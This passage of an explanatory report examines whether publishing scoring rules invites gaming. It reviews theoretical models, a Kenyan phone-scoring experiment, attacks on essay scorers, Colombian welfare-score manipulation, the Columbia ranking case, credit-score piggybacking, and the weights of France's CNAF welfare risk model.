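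The lender in this model raises its cut-off because it expects people to game the rule well, yet oddly withholds the information they need to do so. A lender that expected people not to know the rule would set a lower cut-off. Ghalme and colleagues agree that a hidden rule can sometimes work better than an open one. Their result is best read as a warning against combining a strict cut-off with a hidden rule.

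### Rules that change from year to year

Many operators revise their rules, and applicants often know the old ones. Universities in some countries, for instance, publish last year's admission cut-offs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied an operator that judges people one after another and corrects its rule when it makes mistakes. In their model, if the operator hides the current rule, people prepare for a weighted average of the earlier ones. The most recent of these has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1 and a higher γ means people give older rules more weight.

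Shao and colleagues compared the worst-case number of mistakes when the current rule is hidden with the number when everyone knows it. Hiding the rule can multiply the mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. Even if the operator finds the right rule quickly, it keeps misjudging people until they forget the old rules and stop preparing for them.

In other situations the multiplier is the largest number of real profiles that can end up looking the same. Someone who knows that she can't pass has no reason to change her features, so if the operator wrongly refuses her, it sees her real features and can learn from the error. Someone who is guessing may change her features anyway, and the operator then can't tell which of several real profiles it has refused.

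These results describe the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the order of applicants to cause as much trouble as possible. Shao and colleagues also assume that some perfect rule exists and that the operator learns the truth about everyone, including the people it refused, which a bank never does. Their model describes delayed disclosure better than lasting secrecy, because the people in it know every past rule exactly. An operator that publishes its weights a year late may get the drawbacks of both disclosure and secrecy, with applicants who put a lot of effort into passing last year's test.

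### Publishing a lottery between rules

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, propose that an operator publish several scoring rules and the probability of using each, then draw one at random for each applicant after she has applied.

Suppose a lender has one rule based on savings and another based on time in the current job, and an unqualified applicant fails both. Faking either costs her 1.5, and a loan is worth 2 to her. If the lender used only the savings rule, she would fake her savings. If the lender instead chose between the rules by coin toss, faking one would cost 1.5 for half a chance at the loan, which is worth 1, and faking both would cost 3 to gain 2, so she would fake neither. Someone who already passes one rule wouldn't fake the other either, because she would spend 1.5 to raise her chance from a half to one, a gain worth only 1.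 If faking is cheaper but nobody can satisfy both rules at once, people still fake one, but they get the loan only half the time.

The best lottery can never be less accurate than the best single rule, because giving one rule a probability of 100% also counts as a lottery. It is more accurate if the people it discourages from gaming are mostly unqualified. Lotteries work best with rules that are each accurate but that people would have to game in different ways.

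Geary and Gouk tested this with decision trees, which are rules made of a series of yes-or-no questions. As they varied how hard gaming was, a lottery between two trees beat the best single tree by up to 15 percentage points on house price data, 8 on credit data and 13 on card fraud data. The lottery made no difference when gaming was very hard or very easy, and it did slightly worse at one level of difficulty in the credit data. Adding more trees brought little further benefit.

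They also compared the lottery with secrecy. At first, hiding a single tree, or hiding it in a published list of candidates, worked at least as well as the open lottery. This doesn't contradict Ghalme and colleagues, because the researchers had chosen the hidden tree to account for applicants not knowing it. But the advantage did not last. In the card fraud data, it disappeared once people had pooled about 100 decisions, even though 5% of the shared reports were false. Pooling can't defeat a lottery in the same way because there is no single rule to discover.

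If a lender chooses its rule at random, two people with identical features can get different answers, which is an obvious objection. Geary and Gouk reply that a high fixed cut-off is also unfair, since the lender knowingly turns away good applicants who can't game. The comparison is reasonable, but an applicant may find it harder to accept losing a random draw than missing a cut-off. The lender would also have to stop people from reapplying until they drew the easier rule, and somebody would have to check that the draw really was random.

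### When disclosure changes the people

In all the models so far, people can change their features without changing the underlying trait that the score is meant to measure. Publishing a rule may benefit the operator if changing a feature can also change that trait.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, consider a firm that hires at a fixed wage and can't tell strong applicants from weak ones. It can see whether they have a degree, which makes anyone more productive and costs strong applicants less to obtain. It can also see something like whether they wear glasses, which does nothing for productivity but happens to be commoner among strong applicants. In the model,

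productivity = α if the applicant is strong + β if she has a degree

Everyone knows that degrees matter, but nobody thinks of buying glasses until the firm discloses that they matter too. Once it publishes the rule, everybody buys a pair because glasses are cheap, and wearing them no longer predicts anything. Disclosure should do the most harm in this case.

Take a wage of 100, with α at 160 and β at 40. Half of the applicants are strong, and 80% of the strong and 20% of the weak wear glasses. Suppose a degree costs a strong applicant 60. Under secrecy she won't take one, because her chance of being hired is already 80%, and raising it to 100% is worth only 20 to her. The firm hires everyone with glasses. Out of 100 applicants that is 40 strong and 10 weak ones, and it makes a profit of 1,400. What happens after disclosure depends on the cost of the degree:

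| Cost of a degree (strong / weak) | Who takes one after disclosure | Firm's profit, secret → open | Strong applicant's average gain, secret → open | Weak applicant's average gain, secret → open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 120 | Strong applicants only | 1,400 → 5,000 | 80 → 40 | 20 → 0 |
| 60 / 90 | Everyone | 1,400 → 2,000 | 80 → 40 | 20 → 10 |
| 110 / 120 | Nobody | 1,400 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 20 → 0 |

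In the top row, strong applicants can no longer rely on their glasses to stand out, so they get degrees. Weak applicants can't afford to do the same, so the firm ends up with a better signal than the one it disclosed. In the middle row, everyone gets a degree, and the firm can't tell strong applicants from weak ones. It still gains from a more productive workforce, but only if a degree adds more than 34 to productivity. In the bottom row, a degree costs more than the job pays, and the firm hires nobody because it has lost its only way of choosing.

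The applicants lose in every row, because they either pay for degrees they could do without before or lose their chance of a job. Wang and colleagues found that when the firm prefers openness, the applicants usually prefer secrecy, and vice versa, although at some costs both prefer the same policy. This is a problem for campaigners who want scoring rules published for the sake of the people being scored.

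More surprisingly, disclosure can become more attractive to the firm as the glasses become a better predictor. The better they predict, the less reason strong applicants have to get a degree, and the more the firm can gain by ignoring the glasses. Because the gain comes from ignoring the glasses rather than from openness itself, any other believable promise to ignore them would work equally well. The gain also requires that some feature raises productivity and that the firm knows which one.

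Often the operator doesn't know, as with the library and its text reminders. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) observe in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that an operator can find out by publishing a rule and watching what happens. The library could announce at one branch, but not at another, that signing up for reminders improves a borrower's score, and then compare how many laptops come back late at each. If more borrowers sign up at the first branch but no more laptops come back on time, the extra sign-ups were gaming.

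In their method, the operator first measures outcomes with no rule in force. It then publishes a separate rule for each feature, rewarding only that feature, and records how much the average outcome improves under each rule. A rule that weights the features by those improvements encourages people to raise the average outcome the most. The operator doesn't need to know how people can change their features, and it can run all the tests at once on separate groups.

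A rule that encourages the right behaviour may still predict badly, however. Shavit and colleagues imagine a car insurer that can't observe how carefully people drive. Buying a new car improves people's safety by 2 units because they drive more carefully to protect it. Getting a motorcycle licence teaches them skills that improve their safety by 1 unit, but also gives them a taste for thrills that reduces it by 2. Minivan drivers are careful because many are parents, but buying a minivan doesn't change how anyone drives.

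An insurer that wants fewer accidents should reward new cars, even though a new car does nothing for safety by itself. An insurer that only wants to predict accidents may do better by rewarding minivans. If it wants its weights to show the direct effect of each feature, it has to give credit for a motorcycle licence, even though doing so will cause more accidents. These goals stop conflicting if the insurer can observe everything that affects safety, and the paper's method recovers the true effect of every feature only in that case.

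The experiments also make the operator's predictions worse during testing, and they require new people for every round and outcomes that arrive quickly. A library finds out within weeks whether a laptop is late, but an employer may wait years to learn whether a hire was a good one.

### Known costs and perfect reasoning

Nearly all of these results assume that people work out their best response exactly, and most assume that the operator knows how hard it is for people to game the score. If the lender thinks people can add thirty points when they can add only twenty, its cut-off of 630 rejects everyone who scored 600 to 609 before gaming, however hard they game. If people can add forty, unqualified people who scored 590 to 599 before gaming can get loans.

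Hardt and colleagues tested how much such errors matter, using 7,076 user comments, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian website for reviewing local places. They assigned a rough burden to each change a spammer might make. Deleting a web link is a heavy burden, because the link is the point of the message, while adding words is a light one. They then simulated spammers who faced different burdens from those the rule assumed. The rule still beat a standard spam filter that ignored gaming, even when there was only a little gaming. This is encouraging, but the simulated spammers still calculated their best responses perfectly. Hardt and colleagues also proved that when the burdens have no simple structure, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for large problems.

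The assumption that people reason perfectly is harder to defend. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to respond optimally and that they learn slowly. Self-published romance novelists, for example, swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest raising a cut-off gradually as such knowledge spreads.

The number of people who game a score matters at least as much as how well they do it. Suppose one in ten of the lender's applicants adds thirty points. Among 100 applicants, one at each score from 550 to 649, a cut-off of 600 then lets in about 3 bad borrowers, while a cut-off of 630 turns away about 27 good ones. When scores are spread evenly, the higher cut-off results in fewer mistakes only if more than half of the applicants near it game the score. If what they do to add points also makes them better borrowers,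 as paying off a debt might, even a majority gaming the score isn't enough to justify the higher cut-off.

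## Experiments and field data on gaming of known and secret rules

Few researchers have measured how much people game a real score, because operators usually can't see what people's features would have been without scoring. The most careful attempt is an experiment in Nairobi, where researchers recorded people's phone use and then paid them to change it. The other evidence comes from attacks on essay-marking software and from politicians, a university and borrowers who gamed scores on their own initiative.

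### The same rule, hidden and disclosed

Some lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by scoring how applicants use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) imitated such a lender with an app that 1,557 adults installed. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as how many texts people sent and how full they kept the battery. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash each week instead, up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about ten US dollars). The average payout was close to the size of a typical phone loan, about five dollars.

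In some weeks the payment didn't depend on what people did, so the researchers could see how each person normally used the phone. In other weeks the app paid for a single behavior, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. Each extra shilling offered per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, though the margin of error is wide. Each extra shilling offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Payments also had side effects. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring.

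The researchers used these weeks to estimate how hard each feature is to change. In their model, changing a feature by d units takes effort worth ½cd², where c is larger for features that are harder to change. If the rule pays β for each unit, the most profitable change is

d = β / c

For texts sent, c is about 0.035, so a payment of one shilling per text should produce about 29 extra texts. For calls made, c is 0.48, so the same payment per call should produce about two extra calls. People also differ in how easily they can change their behaviour, and a person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as one at the 10th.

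These differences between people damage a score more than the average change does. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the operator could subtract 29 from every total and lose nothing, much as the lender did by raising its cut-off. It can't make that correction if some people send 40 extra texts and others send 20, and it doesn't know which people sent how many.

In the last stage, the app offered people a reward if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Each week the researchers randomly chose who would see the rule. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, people facing a hidden rule learned what the app was predicting and that it would use their calls, texts and app use. People facing a disclosed rule also saw the formula in words, with sliders to calculate what they would earn. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent,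 minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

The researchers also drew lots between two ways of building the rule. They fitted the ordinary rule to the weeks in which people had no reason to change anything. They chose the robust rule to be as accurate as possible after people had responded to it in the way the model predicts. The two rules for guessing income had these weights, in shillings per text or call:

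| Feature | Difficulty of changing it (c) | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | not used |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | not used | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and removes most of the weight on the number of texts sent.

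People who saw the income formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts than in ordinary weeks. The formula rewarded both changes, but either could have been due to chance. At the ordinary rule's rates, they were worth about 15 shillings, or 15 US cents. The pattern is clearer across all the targets. When the rule was disclosed, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with only 39% when it was hidden. With the rule hidden, about a fifth of the changes went in the wrong direction by more than chance would explain. People who couldn't see the rule apparently tried to look like high earners or intelligent people, but had the wrong idea of how such people use their phones.

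To measure accuracy, the researchers compared what the app paid each person with what it should have paid. Someone with the trait in question should have received 1,000 shillings, for example, and someone without it nothing. They squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root, so large mistakes count for more. Across all eight targets the typical error was:

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
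|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure therefore raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. An operator that switched to the robust rule when it disclosed would see its error rise by only 9.3%. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, put this increase at about 8%. Both increases are relative to the ordinary rule's error when hidden. The robust rule's own error was 11% higher when disclosed than when hidden. It was still clearly lower than the ordinary rule's error once both rules were public, although the difference was not statistically significant for the income target alone.

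The researchers' model predicted that the ordinary rule's error after disclosure would be $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. People gamed the rule, but far less effectively than someone who works out the best response to every weight. This is a reason to treat the large losses in purely mathematical models as upper limits. For the robust rule, which leaves less to gain from gaming, the model's prediction of $4.02 was close to the actual error.

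Even the 23% is probably more than a typical score would lose. The researchers preferred targets for which the two rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge in the appendix that this favours targets that are sensitive to gaming. Four of the eight targets were themselves measures of phone use or social contacts, which participants could easily change directly, for example by sending more texts. The app also openly invited people to imitate a type and did not penalise them for it. On the other hand, participants had only a week to respond and a few dollars to gain, while a loan or a welfare payment can be worth months of effort.

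The phone features also explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the experiment is weak evidence about scores that predict well. The analysis leaves out people who didn't upload their data and one full week lost to a server failure. The robust rule still performed better when the researchers added back the weeks they had dropped for technical reasons.

The disclosed version revealed the exact features, their direction and their weights together, so we can't tell which of them people needed to game the score. The hidden group's mistakes suggest that knowing the general kind of data isn't enough. This gives some support to Cofone and Strandburg's view that an operator can safely describe its inputs if it withholds the weights. The experiment didn't test cut-offs, because payments rose smoothly with the score.

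An operator could try simpler precautions than the robust rule. One is to leave out every feature that is easy to change, but some of those features are informative. Average battery level was among the better predictors in the Kenyan data, and almost anyone can charge a phone more often. Another is to refit the ordinary rule each time people adapt. In simulations using the Kenyan estimates, refitting performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For the intelligence target, it eventually did worse than never refitting.

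The robust rule requires the operator to know how hard each feature is to change, which is difficult to guess accurately. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different kinds of phone use. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates.

### Writers who know what an essay scorer counts

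A program that marks essays can't measure the quality of writing directly, so it measures proxies. ETS, the American testing organisation, built one called e-rater and had writers who knew how it worked try to produce essays it would score wrongly. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) concluded that the program could misjudge essays if an important exam relied on it alone. ETS used the result, and *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions flag essays of this kind.

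This is roughly what O'Neil hoped would happen when people game a model, but another attack followed. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program Perelman helped build that fills incoherent prose with the proxies that essay scorers reward. Several scorers gave its essays high marks. In 2018 ETS researchers reported a new flag that recognises the generator's essays. Perelman thinks this misses the point, because no student could run the generator in an exam room. He wanted to show that a student could put the same proxies into a bad essay by hand, and the flag won't necessarily recognise such an essay.

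Neither attack depended on the exact weights. A writer who knows that a scorer rewards long words can use more of them without knowing how many points each one earns. Both attacks show that a bad essay can fool the software, but they were the work of a few determined experts and don't show how often ordinary candidates' essays fool it. They also concern programs that add up measured features. A language model that grades against a published rubric has no short list of features to exploit, so the old results are a poor guide to how well it would grade essays by writers who have read the rubric.

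### Officials with the formula

Most of the people who gamed Colombia's poverty score, SISBEN, were not the ones being scored. The government used SISBEN to allocate welfare benefits, including health insurance, and households below a cut-off were eligible. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for manipulation in the pattern of scores.

Their method relies on the fact that the number of households at each level of poverty has no natural jump at an administrative cut-off. About as many should score one point below it as one point above. If, hypothetically, 1,500 households scored just below and 500 just above, somebody probably moved about 500 across. Camacho and Conover found a sharp break of this kind exactly at the cut-off, and it appeared after local officials had received the formula.

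The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, as the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011), also reports. This suggests that politicians and officials lowered scores to win votes, since families have the same reason to want health insurance whether or not the mayor's seat is safe. Some families seem to have manipulated their scores too. Björkegren and colleagues quote Camacho and Conover on anecdotes of people hiding their assets and even "borrowing and lending children." They also cite an estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national budget for health and social security.

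Officials could use the weights to work out which answers to change, and by how much, to get a household past the cut-off. If they had known only the cut-off, they could still have made a household look poorer but would have had to guess how much poorer was enough. The precision of the break therefore suggests that the weights mattered. But officials everywhere received the formula, so the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The scores also don't show whether the families who crossed the cut-off were really poor, and the formula may have wrongly excluded some of them before.

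Even before officials had the formula, some local politicians were timing the household interviews around elections, so secrecy had not kept politics out of the system. An auditor can look for a break in the scores using only the cut-off and the number of households at each score, which is much less information than the weights needed to lower a particular family's score. Colombia gave those weights to local officials, who were best placed to misuse them. If an agency must share weights with its local offices, it could also publish the distribution of scores so that anyone could look for breaks.

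Families can respond to a score without knowing its formula. Björkegren and colleagues describe an Indonesian study in which a census included a question about owning a flat-screen television. In a follow-up survey, people who had been asked that question underreported owning one by 16%. Nobody had told them how much weight a television carried, but they could guess from the question that owning one would make them look less poor.

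### A published ranking with unchecked figures

The American magazine US News & World Report ranks universities by a published formula, and the universities supply many of the figures. By 2021 Columbia University had climbed to second place. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, doubted the figures behind the climb, checked them against other sources and published his findings in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022).

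Columbia had told US News that 96.5% of its teaching staff outside the medical school were full-time, but its own reports to the US Department of Education suggested about 74%. It claimed to have one member of staff for every six students, but Thaddeus's executive summary puts the figure at between eight and eleven students under US News's prescribed method. According to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side, Columbia's provost admitted in September 2022 that the university had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" to count class sizes and staff with the highest degree in their field. US News then moved Columbia from second place to eighteenth, according to The Hill's *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained*.

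Universities can't have needed the weights to game the ranking. Any administrator can guess that small classes and full-time professors make a university look better, though published weights do show which figure is most worth improving. The greater weakness was that US News didn't audit the figures universities reported. People in the Kenyan experiment had to actually send the texts or make the calls, whereas a university could raise its score by reporting a different number.

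The published method also helped to expose the errors. Thaddeus could recalculate the student ratio because US News had specified how to count it, and he could check the share of full-time staff because the government collects the same figure. Spending on teaching was harder to check because US News doesn't publish the amounts that universities report, even though a university gains by reporting more.

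Columbia declined to submit data for the new ranking, so US News had to place it without them. The fall of sixteen places therefore doesn't measure how much the university had gained from its wrong figures, and Thaddeus himself ridiculed the idea that Columbia was now the eighteenth-best university in the country. The wrong figures also don't prove that anyone at Columbia meant to deceive. This is a single case from a university with a sceptical mathematician on its staff, so it can't be used to estimate how many others send in figures that nobody checks.

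### Gaming a secret credit score

American credit scores are the best-known case of companies keeping a formula secret to prevent gaming. Secrecy has not stopped people from trying to game the scores, and one method of doing so became a business. When Björkegren and colleagues searched the web for "hack your credit score", they found more than 50,000 sites.

American credit card holders can add authorised users, who may spend on the account without being liable for the debt. Since 1975 a Federal Reserve rule has required lenders that consider credit histories to count such accounts when the holder is the applicant's spouse. The rule responded to complaints from women whose joint accounts appeared only in their husbands' records. But lenders don't tell the credit bureaus which authorised users are married to the account holder, so scoring models traditionally counted these accounts for all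 authorised users.

An authorised user also receives the whole history of the account at once, so someone who joins a well-managed ten-year-old account today has ten years of good payments on her record as soon as the lender reports it. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) reports that companies began to sell this from 2007. The customer pays a fee, part of which goes to an account holder willing to add a stranger. She rents only the history and gets no card or account number, so she can't spend anything.

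Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve used a scoring model that staff there had built from about 300,000 credit records to imitate commercial models. They simulated how people's scores would change if they became authorised users on an old account with a good payment history. Scores could rise a lot, especially for people with few accounts or short histories. The researchers couldn't see which real accounts people had rented, so they could estimate how much a customer might gain but not how many customers there were. More than a third of the people the model could score had at least one authorised-user account, but most of these were presumably ordinary family arrangements.

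Relatives can also distort a person's credit score by adding them to a credit card. Money, a personal finance site, reported on a study of people added this way, often before they were old enough to borrow on their own. Their scores rose by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. They were later more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on payments than people who had started with the same score without such help. The researchers concluded that borrowed histories "systematically inflate credit scores relative to true credit quality." Many of the relatives may only have wanted to help a teenager get started, but a lender that relied on the score would still have misjudged the teenager.

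Customers of the rental companies needed to know that old accounts with good payment records help, which is common knowledge, and that the model counted other people's accounts. They didn't need to know the weights. This limits Cofone and Strandburg's argument for withholding weights, because keeping them secret does little to protect a score when a single feature clearly raises it and someone is selling that feature.

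People can also work out a hidden rule by testing it. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study which loans a phone lender in Africa approved. After several months he understood the pattern well enough to take $30,000 in one day, and then disappeared. They also cite a study of a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile, where more inspections could help sellers learn how the inspectors worked and evade the ban more effectively.

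Secrecy may still be useful. Nobody has compared the American scores with the same scores under a published formula, and publication might have revealed other weaknesses that borrowers haven't yet found. But the evidence shows that an operator needs to repair exploitable features whether or not it publishes them. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, responded to the rental business by giving authorised-user accounts less weight. Some card issuers no longer report authorised users to the bureaus, according to SavvyMoney's *What is Credit Piggybacking?*. The article also mentions a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused a company of cheating customers with promises to repair their credit through piggybacking.

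A more thorough fix would be to ignore these accounts altogether, as VantageScore, a competing credit score, already did when Avery and colleagues wrote. They rebuilt the Federal Reserve model without these accounts and found that most people's scores hardly changed, while the model's predictions became slightly less accurate. Married women, whom the 1975 rule was meant to protect and who might have had the most to lose, no longer depended on their husbands' accounts for their credit records by the time of the study. They had an average of 16.69 accounts of their own or held jointly, compared with 16.72 for married men.

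## What audits of welfare risk scores found once the weights were released

France's family-benefits fund, CNAF, pays housing aid, family allowances, an in-work benefit and a minimum income to 13.8 million households. Every month it gives each household a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the household is more likely to have been overpaid, according to the court complaint that Amnesty International (2024) published in English. Staff in local benefit offices choose which files to check from a list sorted by score. In January 2026 CNAF put the weights online, so outsiders can now compare what they learn from the weights with what they previously had to learn from other records.

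### How the weights came out

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, had been asking CNAF for the code since at least 2022. CNAF refused to release the version it was using, but in March 2023 it handed over parts of older versions. The group used these to work out the features and odds ratios of the 2010 and 2014 models. It lists low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits among the factors that raise a household's score. According to a member's question published by the Assemblée nationale, more than twenty associations asked CNAF in an open letter in February 2024 to stop using such algorithms.

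Fifteen organisations asked CNAF's director to abandon the score, but CNAF didn't. The director's silence counted in law as a refusal from 16 September 2024, according to a brief on the website of ANAS, a social workers' association and one of the fifteen. On 15 October, the organisations took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more have since joined them.

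On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code and coefficients of a new model it had just brought into use. Five days later it filed a court brief in which it still defended the secrecy of the code and didn't mention the publication, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, the applicants' reply of 30 January. On 28 January the applicants had asked for the previous model, built in 2018, and they had no answer when they filed their reply. They could therefore read all the weights of a model introduced sixteen months after the refusal they were challenging, but not those of the model in use at the time of the refusal.

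La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### What went into the 2026 model

CNAF checks 6,000 randomly chosen files in depth each year. Its statisticians fitted the new model to two years of these checks, about 12,000 files covering October 2021 to March 2023, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). If inspectors had picked the files instead, the model would partly reflect their habits.

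The model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least 600 euros over at least six months. In the sample, 18% of households had been. Underpayments don't count towards the score, although they make up a quarter of the money corrected by checks. CNAF says it leaves them out because only 10% of underpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments.

The 600-euro limit was carried over from the 2018 model. Benefits have risen with prices since then, so the same limit now catches smaller errors in real terms. An ethics working group with outside members discussed what a limit of 1,000 euros would change. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) records that nobody could tell without building another complete model, which would take too much work. Outsiders can't tell either, because they have the weights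 but not the 12,000 files.

CNAF chose logistic regression because people can read it. CNAF will keep the weights fixed for several years instead of updating them after each round of checks, to avoid a feedback loop in which the model learns from checks it triggered.

There are really two models. The first covers the period when claimants of the in-work benefit and the minimum income (known as RSA) filled in their own income every three months. It has 17 features:

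- **Household:** whether the claimant and any partner work, whether a child is over 19, what the children do, and whether a guardian manages the file
- **Benefits:** the average monthly amount of all benefits together, and of family allowance, the supplement for larger families, the in-work benefit and RSA
- **Income:** its level relative to the minimum wage, recent adjustments to the income used for calculating benefits, the child-support entry in the quarterly declaration, and changes in self-employment
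- **Changes to the file:** a student keeping a room over the summer, a support plan for someone on RSA, monthly childcare forms, and moves on and off RSA

The second model has 11 features and covers the period since CNAF began filling in claimants' income from payroll data, which it did across most of France in March 2025. A household's score is the average of its scores from the two models, weighted by how many of the past 24 months each covers. From March 2027, only the second model will count.

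CNAF left out sex and address because no benefit rule depends on them in a way that could explain an overpayment. The law does set special conditions for foreigners, but CNAF dropped nationality because it considered the information too sensitive. It also dropped previous checks and disputes, and records of behaviour such as how often people log in or phone. Disability benefits were allowed as candidates but didn't predict well enough to be kept. In January 2026, La Quadrature du Net listed them among the facts that raise a score, but anyone can now check that this was already out of date.

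CNAF has not stated how these exclusions affected accuracy. It tested the first model between April and July 2025. CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) reports that the model beat the 2018 model on both the share of tested files with a long overpayment and the average amount overpaid, but gives no figures. The comparison also reflects several changes at once. The 2018 model relied on data from 2015 to 2017, before reforms of the in-work benefit and housing aid, so newer data could have improved the results even if leaving out sensitive features made them worse. To show the effect of the exclusions, CNAF would have to add those features back, fit the model to the same files and publish the difference in accuracy.

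CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) shows that CNAF kept logistic regression from the old model, so the choice of a readable method was not in itself a step down.

### One family's odds

The annex to CNAF's note prints an odds ratio for every category of every feature, so anyone can multiply them. Take an invented single mother with a ten-year-old and an 18-year-old at university. She earns three-quarters of the minimum wage and gets 600 euros a month in benefits, including 200 euros of in-work benefit. Compare her with a couple who both work, earn more than twice the minimum wage between them and receive only the family allowance for two schoolchildren. Under the first model, their odds ratios are:

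| Feature | Single mother | Couple |
|---|---|---|
| Work of claimant and partner | 1 | 0.8 |
| What the children do | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total benefits | 1.5 | 1 |
| In-work benefit | 1.9 | 1 |
| Income | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Child-support entry | 1.9 | 1 |
| The other eleven features | 1 | 1 |
| **All multiplied together** | **8.9** | **0.4** |

Her odds of a long overpayment are about 22 times the couple's. The annex rounds most ratios to one decimal place, so the true figure could be anywhere from 16 to 31, and calculating it exactly requires the coefficients in the code. The annex also omits the model's starting value, so it gives relative odds but not probabilities. If the couple's chance were 3%, hers would be 41%, about 14 times as high.

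Under the second model her product is 3.6 and theirs is 0.32, so the gap shrinks to a factor of about 11. Payroll data remove some of the errors that low-wage workers used to make when they filled in the forms themselves.

### Findings that needed the weights

Several things in the model, including how it treats child support, are visible only to someone who has the numbers for each category. CNAF's summary diagram describes the risk as higher where child support is present. But in the annex, the odds ratio is 1.9 both for households that declare child support and for those that declare they get none. The ratio is 1 only for households to which the question doesn't apply. These households make up 45% of the sample, and 7% of them had a long overpayment, compared with 26% of those who answered no.

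The feature therefore appears to mark everyone who files the quarterly income declaration, that is, people who claim the in-work benefit or RSA, and seems to have little to do with child support. It appears to nearly double these people's odds before the model counts either benefit. La Quadrature du Net treats the feature as discrimination by family situation and by poverty. This reading seems to weaken the complaint about family situation and strengthen the one about poverty.

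The feature for work has a similar problem. The working group found that 98% of single-parent families fall into a category called "other situations", which also contains single people without children and couples in which only the claimant's partner works. The category has an odds ratio of 1 because CNAF chose it as the reference against which the other categories are measured, but the group took the ratio to mean that the category carries no extra risk. If CNAF had chosen two-earner couples as the reference, every household's score would be the same, but "other situations" would have a ratio of 1.25 and households with an inactive partner would have about 1.6 instead of 1.3.

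The applicants make the same mistake from the other side when they argue that the model discriminates directly wherever a feature tied to a protected characteristic has an odds ratio above 1. Whether a ratio is above 1 depends on the reference category, so an agency could pass this test by choosing a different one. A better test is how much the odds differ between the groups. In this model, a working single mother's odds are 25% higher than those of a couple with two jobs, all else being equal, and she can't get the couple's lower ratio without a second earner.

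The applicants' argument is stronger when they reject CNAF's justification for using such features. CNAF argues that it needs facts about income and family to work out what each household is owed. The applicants reply that needing a fact to calculate a benefit is different from needing it to decide whom to investigate.

The weights also reveal a feature that could discourage claimants from using their right to correct the income that CNAF now fills in for them. The second model multiplies claimants' odds by 2.9 if they correct it downwards in at least two declarations, by more than 150 euros a month on average, and the unit responsible hasn't verified the changes. No other ratio in that model is higher. For the single mother, it would raise the gap with the couple from 11 to about 33.

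The evidence behind the 2.9 is odd. The 12,000 files end in March 2023, and CNAF only began pre-filling declarations in October 2024, so nobody in the sample had corrected a pre-filled one. CNAF instead estimated the ratio by comparing what people had declared with the payroll data. But people who forgot to declare part of their wages are not much like people who read a figure supplied by CNAF and object to it. CNAF told its ethics committee that real corrections are very rare and usually wrong, which would justify some extra weight, but it didn't say how often they are wrong. Whether someone corrected a declaration is also the only behavioural data that CNAF kept in the model.

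CNAF's note describes this feature as raising the risk score by a factor of 2.9, which confuses odds with probability. For a household with a 40% chance of an overpayment, multiplying the odds by 2.9 raises that chance to 66%, while multiplying the probability would give an impossible 116%. The code presumably does the arithmetic correctly, but officials who use the note to train inspectors could pass on the error.

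Some weights are based on few households. In roughly 120 files, about 1% of the sample, someone had recently started or stopped self-employment, and about 55 of those files had a long overpayment. The odds ratio for this feature is 1.8, but a rough calculation from those counts suggests the true value could be anywhere between 1.3 and 2.6. The annex gives no margins of error, so readers have to work out which ratios are reliable.

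### Findings that needed other records

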